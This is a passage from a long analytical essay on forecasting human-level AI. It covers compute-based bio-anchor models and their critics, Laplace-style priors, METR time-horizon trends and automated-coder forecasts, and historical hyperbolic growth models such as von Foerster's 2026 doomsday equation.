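The lower rows also depend on growth that can't last. Suppose the September 2025 run cost $500 million (an invented figure) and the price of compute keeps halving every two and a half years. The 10³⁰ run would then cost about $270 billion, just under Cotra's spending limit of 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion. The 10³⁶ run would cost $25 quadrillion, about two hundred times the world's annual output. Developers can also make each run longer, but not by much, since a five-year run would be out of date before it finished.

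Once spending can no longer rise, further progress comes only from cheaper chips and better algorithms. At Cotra's rates, these together shrink the gap between available and required computing power by a factor of about 1.7 a year, so each further factor of ten takes about four years. This slowdown affects the shape of the forecast as well as its median, because the chance of success in any one year is high while spending is growing fast and falls if the boom ends without success.

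### Does the brain tell us anything?

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computing power is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than its energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is silly because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how either would use calculation to produce intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks the comparison of computing power looks reasonable only because of this ignorance.

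Yudkowsky does point to one difference between brains and chips, which is speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. Some tasks take far more computation when done the brain's way than the chip's. More generally, the compute that developers need depends on how much they know about building minds. Yudkowsky accepts that the amount needed will fall and the supply will grow until, at some point, there is enough. But to find the date, a forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much compute is enough at each level of it, and he says that nobody can work out either.

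Defenders of the report reply that the watts comparison leaves out the main evidence, which is that AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers gave them more compute. If they had improved in the same way with each extra watt, and had begun to see and recognise speech as their power use approached the brain's, watts would be worth extrapolating too. The defenders also deny that Cotra's argument requires machines to work as brains do. They argue that by the time somebody can afford to train a giant network by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper method. Epoch AI similarly calls the brute-force date a "soft upper bound".

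That reply seems right, but it supports an upper bound rather than a median. If routes that need less computing power are likely, the 50% date should come before the one Cotra calculated. She still treated her result as a central estimate, because the model also leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She thought that leaving out these obstacles made the early probabilities too high, and that leaving out undiscovered routes made the late ones too low. It is hard to say how well the two errors cancel.

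The bound also fails if brute force doesn't work at all. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that a network built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large developers made it. Later events bear on this empirical disagreement.

### A forecast from failure alone

In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, asked when someone should expect human-level AI if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. This approach did not involve any comparison with the brain.

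The traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. If each year counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. The yearly chance falls after each new failure, and the chance of at least one success by 2100 is 55%.

However, the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for 1956. For the "informative" part of the method, Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller number, based on how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. If the chance in the first year is 1/*k*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*k* + *n*). With *k* = 300, chosen here for illustration, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the total chance from then on is about 8% by 2050 and 18% by 2100.

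Davidson also ran versions that define an attempt as a certain amount of research effort or compute instead of a year. Both have been growing fast, so these versions fit more attempts into the next few decades and make early success more likely. Epoch AI lists his overall probabilities as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Cotra's probability for 2050 was about four times as high.

The answer again depends heavily on *k*, which is hard to know. With *k* = 100 the chance of human-level AI by 2100 rises to 33%, and with *k* = 1,000 it falls to 7%. Even 7% would be a serious chance of something so important, so the calculation is a useful reply to anyone who thinks human-level AI this century is too far-fetched to consider. It is much less useful to someone who has evidence about the machines themselves. When each year is treated as one attempt, a year that produces a far better AI system,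 but not a human-level one, counts only as another failure and slightly lowers the forecast for the next year.

### How the compute forecasts have held up

By 2026, Cotra's main premise had held up well, but her predicted date had not. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but algorithms became about 200% more efficient each year, rather than the roughly 30% she had expected. Because training compute also grew about 3.6-fold a year, this threefold annual gain in efficiency meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

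Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, with 44 times less compute, meaning that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers find it easier to improve at a narrow test with a clear score. Later research suggested adjusting towards faster progress instead, because efficiency improves faster on tasks at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

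A rough calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor, near the middle of Cotra's range, is 3 × 10³⁴. Her rates for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, which would close the gap in 2049. At 10.7-fold a year, it would close in 2031. Davidson's more elaborate 2023 model, which lets AI speed up research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into that model, it gave 2030.

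The match between 2030 and the current mood, which Astral Codex Ten remarks on, is a weak test because the year hasn't come yet and the forecasters who now expect human-level AI around then have been watching the same trends in compute. In 2016, Muehlhauser similarly noticed that expert opinion agreed with Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations, and suspected that the experts had been reading them. Sarma and colleagues note that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups look for flaws in them, as happens with climate models.

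There is better evidence on whether adding compute keeps improving AI. Larger training runs have continued to produce more capable systems, and those of 2026 are well beyond GPT-4, so Yudkowsky's suspicion about scaling looks wrong, or at least too strong. This isn't quite the test he had in mind, because developers have also changed their methods, notably by letting models do more calculation before they answer. His forecast that human-level AI would arrive well before 2050, whether through deep learning or something new, has held up better.

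We have learned less about the requirement itself. The simplest lifetime figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, is too low, since the 2025 run used fifty times as much and didn't produce human-level AI. That supports Cotra's decision to raise it. Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI systems already manage tasks that take people hours and the world has not been transformed. This doesn't necessarily follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to get useful feedback in training, and a network trained on short examples might still learn to do long tasks.

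Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it as overconfident because she used fixed values for the trends in prices and algorithms, without allowing for uncertainty in them. In the rough calculation above, changing only the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year moves the crossing from 2049 to 2035.

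## What do trends in measured performance imply?

Forecasters can avoid estimating the unknown compute requirement by measuring what AI systems can already do and how fast they are improving, then extending the trend. They still have to decide how capable a system must be, but they can check current performance and the rate of improvement against data.

The measure they use most is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

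### How METR measures a horizon

METR has collected tasks from software engineering and AI research that take people from a second to more than a day, and it pays skilled people to do them. According to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, participants earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached an eight-hour limit. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The models then try the same tasks with no time limit. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

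METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* = 16 hours and β = 1, a model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours, and its 99% horizon is under ten minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons in this example are close to those reported for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

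A model can therefore have a horizon of two working days and still make mistakes on short tasks. The shape of the curve also affects the measured horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

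### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
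| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

METR warns in its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has too few hard tasks left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for just five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

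METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

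The estimated speed of improvement depends on where the trend line starts. From 2019 onwards, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which is growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year. From 2023 it doubled every 131 days (a factor of about 7 a year), and from 2024 every 89 days (a factor of about 17).

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from using human time as the scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small improvement in a model could therefore raise its measured horizon about fifteenfold, from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the fastest trend includes part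 of this range.

The easy stretch can't explain all the speed, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours just under twelve months later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 3.3 months. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Within two months, after the result for Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) withdrew the guess as much too low.

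The human times are another possible source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time too.

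### From 16 hours to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Getting from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings.

If each doubling takes 89 days, seven doublings take about 20 months, and the year-long horizon arrives around the end of 2027, counting from the spring of 2026. If each takes four months, the total is 28 months and the horizon arrives in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, the total is 49 months and it arrives in the spring of 2030.

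Mistakes about today's horizon matter less than they may seem to. If the true figure is 8 hours, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Even the wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers only 3.6 doublings.

The last step of the calculation is a bigger weakness, because 2,000 hours is more than sixty times as long as any task in the suite that produced the trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, unlike a thermometer. Going from 16 hours to 32 may take a much larger or much smaller improvement than going from one minute to two. Fithian's easy stretch is an example at the short end of the scale, and nobody has comparable data at the long end.

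It is also unclear what a one-year task would be. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people who spend a year on a project usually consult colleagues, change the goal and wait for results. A machine that could do a 2,000-hour programming exercise alone might still be bad at such projects.

### A date for the automated coder

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project used the trend to forecast the arrival of the automated coder. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It comes before the superhuman AI researcher because it requires writing code but not choosing what to investigate.

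The forecasters ask what 80% time horizon such a system would need on METR's scale and how long the trend will take to reach it. A simple version of the calculation, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 4 hours, gives these waits.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Months, at 89 days each | Months, at 4 months each | Months, at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 5.4 | 16 | 22 | 38 |
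| 1 year | 9.0 | 26 | 36 | 63 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | 31 | 42 | 74 |
| 10 years | 12.3 | 36 | 49 | 86 |

Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the simple calculation, the faster doubling brings the date forward by about 16 months and the lower requirement by another 6. His actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is earlier than the spring of 2029 in the table because the group's full model lets the doublings speed up, partly through AI's help with research.

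Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. His doubling time was 4.5 months, slightly longer than Kokotajlo's, but that difference adds less than five months over nine doublings. Most of the two-year gap between their forecasts must therefore come from other assumptions, such as the required horizon or how much the doublings speed up.

The required horizon is a judgement, because it has to be long enough to make up for everything that METR's tasks leave out, and METR's chart doesn't show how long that is. Kokotajlo cut his figure by two-thirds after seeing one good model, which suggests that he wasn't very sure of the old one. But the forecast depends on the required horizon less than one might expect. Raising it from one month to ten years, a factor of 120, adds 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

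The group had other reasons for moving its dates as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and events seemed to be running at about 65% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters still considered the METR trend the best single piece of evidence about when coding would be automated. (They moved their dates forward again in November 2026.)

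### Straight line or runaway curve?

If the doubling time stays constant, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. If the logarithm followed a hyperbolic curve instead, the table above would greatly underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves, ranging from the straight line to the hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability.

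The four measures were METR's horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the analysts fitted every curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the results over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve only because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

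Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

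Because there are so few models on the chart, a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can both fit the past yet give very different forecasts for 2028. The straight lines would mean that developers found a better method in 2024 and that progress has been steady, at a higher speed, since then. Developers might find another such method, or exhaust this one. A hyperbola would mean that progress itself makes further progress faster.

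The ECI gives a rough check on METR's doubling time. Naam relays a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That gain of 20 points in fourteen months implies four doublings, or one every three and a half months. This agrees with METR's recent data, but the check is hardly independent, because the rule is based on the models METR had tested.

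Epoch AI also points out that the measures with faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Fast progress on these measures is therefore little evidence of how quickly models will improve at work that can't be checked automatically.

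### What workers think of the results

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much wider range of work. They selected tasks that a language model could at least help with from the United States Department of Labor's list of job tasks, then had 41 models attempt 12,078 examples of 6,648 such tasks. People with experience of the job rated each result from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits.

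On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, models are projected to complete most of the tasks to an acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and to do better work than an average employee 78% to 91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, because limits on compute or slower progress in algorithms could reduce the pace.

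Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in length reduced the success rate from 60% to about 53%, whereas on the METR-style curve described earlier (β = 1) the rate would fall to 13%. On that curve, an employee would see models go from almost always failing a whole class of long tasks to almost always completing them within a few years. The workers' ratings instead show the models getting gradually better at everything at once.

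The study also shows that a doubling time can be misleading on its own. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's fastest trend, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Because success hardly depends on task length in this study, a small general improvement is enough to double the length.

At that rate, reducing failures from 30% in late 2025 to 1% would take nearly five halvings, or 11 to 14 years, so 99% success would come between 2036 and 2039. Human-level AI in the strict sense needs this kind of reliability in many jobs, because work is not automated if a person must still check every document to find the bad 5%. The study also leaves out purely physical tasks. On the other hand, its newest models date from 2025, and failures could fall faster if AI began to speed up its own development.

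### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

On 21 November 2026, Naam objected to inferring how well AI performs at work from how well it performs on tests. OpenAI and Google have released data on how often their AI agents succeed at internal research tasks. From these data, he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he inferred from the models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

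Some of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The rest probably reflects METR's choice of tasks. Each task needs a clear instruction and an answer that a computer can mark, and much real work has neither.

A constant gap wouldn't change the forecast much. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which delays the date by 15 months at the fastest rate and 35 at the slowest. Naam himself notes that exponential growth makes up a hundredfold shortfall in about seven doublings. The forecasters had also allowed for some of the gap. *AI 2027* predicted that benchmark times would exceed real ones, as Naam acknowledges, and a required horizon of one or three years leaves room for the difference.

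His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The company's own summary of the data, in *Research acceleration* (2026), sounds more impressive. The estimated success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

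Both accounts can be true. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points per month are too few to fix a curve precisely, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October value matches Naam's estimate, and the pattern makes sense because agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, while still failing a fair number of short ones. The first row is more relevant to someone who wants a first attempt to build on, and the second to a company that wants to do without its engineers. At the second row's current rate of improvement, an automated coder would arrive well after 2030.

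Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Other tests from November support the view that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's new suite includes some work that requires judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only begun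 to measure this kind of ability, so there is no trend to extrapolate yet.

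## Does the history of growth point to a date?

METR's record of AI performance goes back only to 2019, but estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years. For most of that time, growth sped up as the totals rose. Several researchers have fitted a curve to this acceleration and calculated the date at which the curve becomes infinite. The best-known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has already passed.

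### How growth can feed on itself

Twice as many people should have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use an idea such as crop rotation at the same time, so each person benefits from all of them. If each person improves technology by the same tiny percentage a year, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, *N*.

In a poor farming society, better technology means more food, so more children survive, until the extra mouths bring income per head back down to subsistence. Population then rises in step with technology, and its growth rate is also proportional to *N*. If that rate is *N*/*C*, where *C* is a constant, the number of people added each year is

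d*N*/d*t* = *N* × *N*/*C* = *N*²/*C*.

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. Its rate of change is −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t*, which equals −1/*C*. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on some date *T*. This gives

1/*N* = (*T* − *t*)/*C*, or *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*).

*N* becomes infinite when 1/*N* reaches zero, at time *T*. The growth rate at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), so it is 1% a year with 100 years left and 2% a year with 50 years left. Each doubling of *N* takes half of the remaining time.

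The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this reasoning in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He found that population growth had indeed been roughly proportional to population for most of the past million years. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas and Australia after rising seas separated them. As the model predicts, the ones that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. But there are only a handful of such cases, and the larger places had other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

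### A doomsday in November 2026

The famous date predates Kremer's model. It comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assume that a growing population limits its own growth, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment.

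They fitted their formula to 24 estimates of world population from the past two thousand years, which it matched to within about 7%:

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola derived above. According to the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30.

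The uncertainty in *T* was 5.5 years either way, so the choice of day was partly a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a contemporary newspaper report that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. The 5.5-year margin covers only the uncertainty in estimating *T* from the data, not the chance that the formula is wrong.

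Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time is about half the time left before the predicted date, so it drops below nine months in the spring of 2025. The objection therefore proves that the formula had to fail eventually, but doesn't rule out its working for the first sixty-five years. The public health expert Harold Dorn went further, predicting in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

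Dorn was wrong about that, as the following comparison shows.

| Date | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | about 60 trillion | about 8.3 billion |

The forecast was slightly too low at first, and population didn't fall below it until around 1993. The economist Javier Birchenall points out in an October 2026 retrospective in *Science* that demographers' projections kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbola consistently did better. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the retrospective.

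### Thirty years of looking right

The acceleration had stopped almost as soon as the paper came out. Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, while the formula's growth rate for that year is only about 1.55%. From then on the real rate fell and the formula's rose, but the population had grown so far above the formula's figure that it took thirty years to fall below it. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The totals alone made the theory look accurate long after its mechanism had broken down.

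It broke down because people began to have fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations: family planning, better contraception, longer education for women, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, so that parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. In the model, extra output always increases the population, but in the twentieth century much of it raised incomes instead, and richer families were smaller. New ideas still raised output, but output no longer raised the population in the same way.

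Von Foerster and his colleagues had hoped for something like this. Their paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, though no central mechanism caused this. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks the forecast was always tongue-in-cheek. He argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was meant to show that people should act before they reached the planet's limits.

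Population is still growing, but the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that puts world fertility below the replacement level for the first time, while Nautilus puts it slightly above. Under either estimate, higher output no longer leads to faster population growth.

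Birchenall argues that the authors treated an exceptional period as if its conditions were permanent. In his example, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic period, when farming spread, would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

The failure of the date also did not show that the formula was beyond repair. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula's parameters, and suggests that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. This is a weakness in the method, because if the date can move by more than seventy years and the formula still matches the history, the history doesn't determine the date very closely.

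### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Kremer's population figures, as DeLong (1998) summarises them, allow a rough test of the hyperbola. Rearranging the formula gives *C* for any two dates as the number of years between them divided by the fall in 1/*N*. If the hyperbola were exact, *C* would be the same in every row.

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year | *C*, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
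| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 0.03% | 39 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% | 71 |
| 1–1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.04% | 470 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 0.09% | 350 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 0.21% | 260 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.51% | 180 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion to 1.8 billion | 0.81% | 180 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.66% | 320 |
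| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion to 6 billion | 1.8% | 210 |

Growth clearly speeds up over the long run, but *C* varies twelvefold. The population estimates from the year 1 onwards, the period von Foerster used, fit a single hyperbola much better than the earlier ones do. A hyperbola through only the first two estimates would have reached infinity in about 217 BC.

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with a rapid change from each to the next. Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three of these periods to estimates of world output. In the fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output actually doubled about every fifteen years over the past century, and Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* attributes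 the difference to an industrial transition that isn't finished.

The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry made it about 140 times faster. If another switch like these happened, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought a new mode of growth seemed to begin once the old one had reached a certain scale, and he expected the next within about a century.

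This forecast rests on just two past transitions, and small changes in the method change it a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson suggested that the economy would switch within about fifty years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, he expected the change within a century or so, with the economy then doubling every month or faster. A forecast that allows a century is also hard to test. Still, his reading is important because it removes the infinity. Exponential growth, however fast, never becomes infinite at a finite date, so there is no *T* to calculate, and the time until the next jump is uncertain.

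### Adding chance to the curve

The economist David Roodman kept the idea of continuous acceleration but added chance to the model. Someone who draws a curve through the data and treats every miss as a separate error can make almost any shape fit. A comment on Ben Garfinkel's critique *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently by Roodman, gives the Manhattan skyline as an example. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) instead has random shocks change the level of output, and later growth starts from the changed level, so a plague or an invention affects everything after it. Running the model many times gives a different path each time and a probability distribution for the date when output becomes infinite.

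Roodman fitted this model to world output since 10,000 BC and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey also gave 2047 for human-level AI, but the match is a coincidence, because Roodman's model dates a different event and contains no information about AI.

Like population, world output has fallen behind the pattern. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on DeLong's figures, lists how long each doubling of output took. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, the next took 100, and the two after that took 40 each. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975. If every later doubling had taken half as long as the one before, output would have become infinite in 1990. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

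In a model like Roodman's, these slow decades are bad luck, after which the old acceleration can resume. He notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and says we can't be sure whether this one is different. The fall in family size is a reason to think it is, because it removed part of the mechanism that had produced the acceleration. Roodman's median therefore seems too early for a world without AI. With AI, the date would depend mostly on when AI arrived, which his model can't predict.

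### How much of the data is guesswork?

Nobody counted the world's population in 1000 BC, so figures for that date are estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note on the available data, traces how much such estimates depend on each other. The economic historian Angus Maddison used a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his own figures, and relied heavily on it for every date before 1500. Kremer and DeLong used the same atlas, so if two of these data sets show the same acceleration, that is hardly independent confirmation.

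The early output figures are also largely derived from the population figures. DeLong noticed that between about 1850 and 1950, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he used this relationship to work out income in earlier periods from estimates of population growth. If a hyperbola fits the population figures for those periods, finding that it also fits the output figures adds little evidence.

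A single doubtful number can also change the pattern. In the table above, growth is 0.12% a year in the millennium before the year 1 and only 0.04% in the millennium after, which looks like a jump followed by a stall and fits Hanson's reading. But if the population in the year 1 was 100 million instead of 170 million, an error that some participants in this debate consider quite possible, the two rates become 0.07% and 0.10%, and growth speeds up smoothly. The ancient data therefore can't show whether history was one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps.

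AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that Hanson disputes the population estimates before 10,000 BC, but finds that its own conclusions about doubling times don't depend much on them. This is fair for the broad pattern, since no plausible error in the estimates could hide an economy in 5000 BC that grew as fast as today's. But the errors matter a great deal for predicting when growth would become infinite, because that date depends on the exact shape of the curve.

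### Replacing people with machines in the loop

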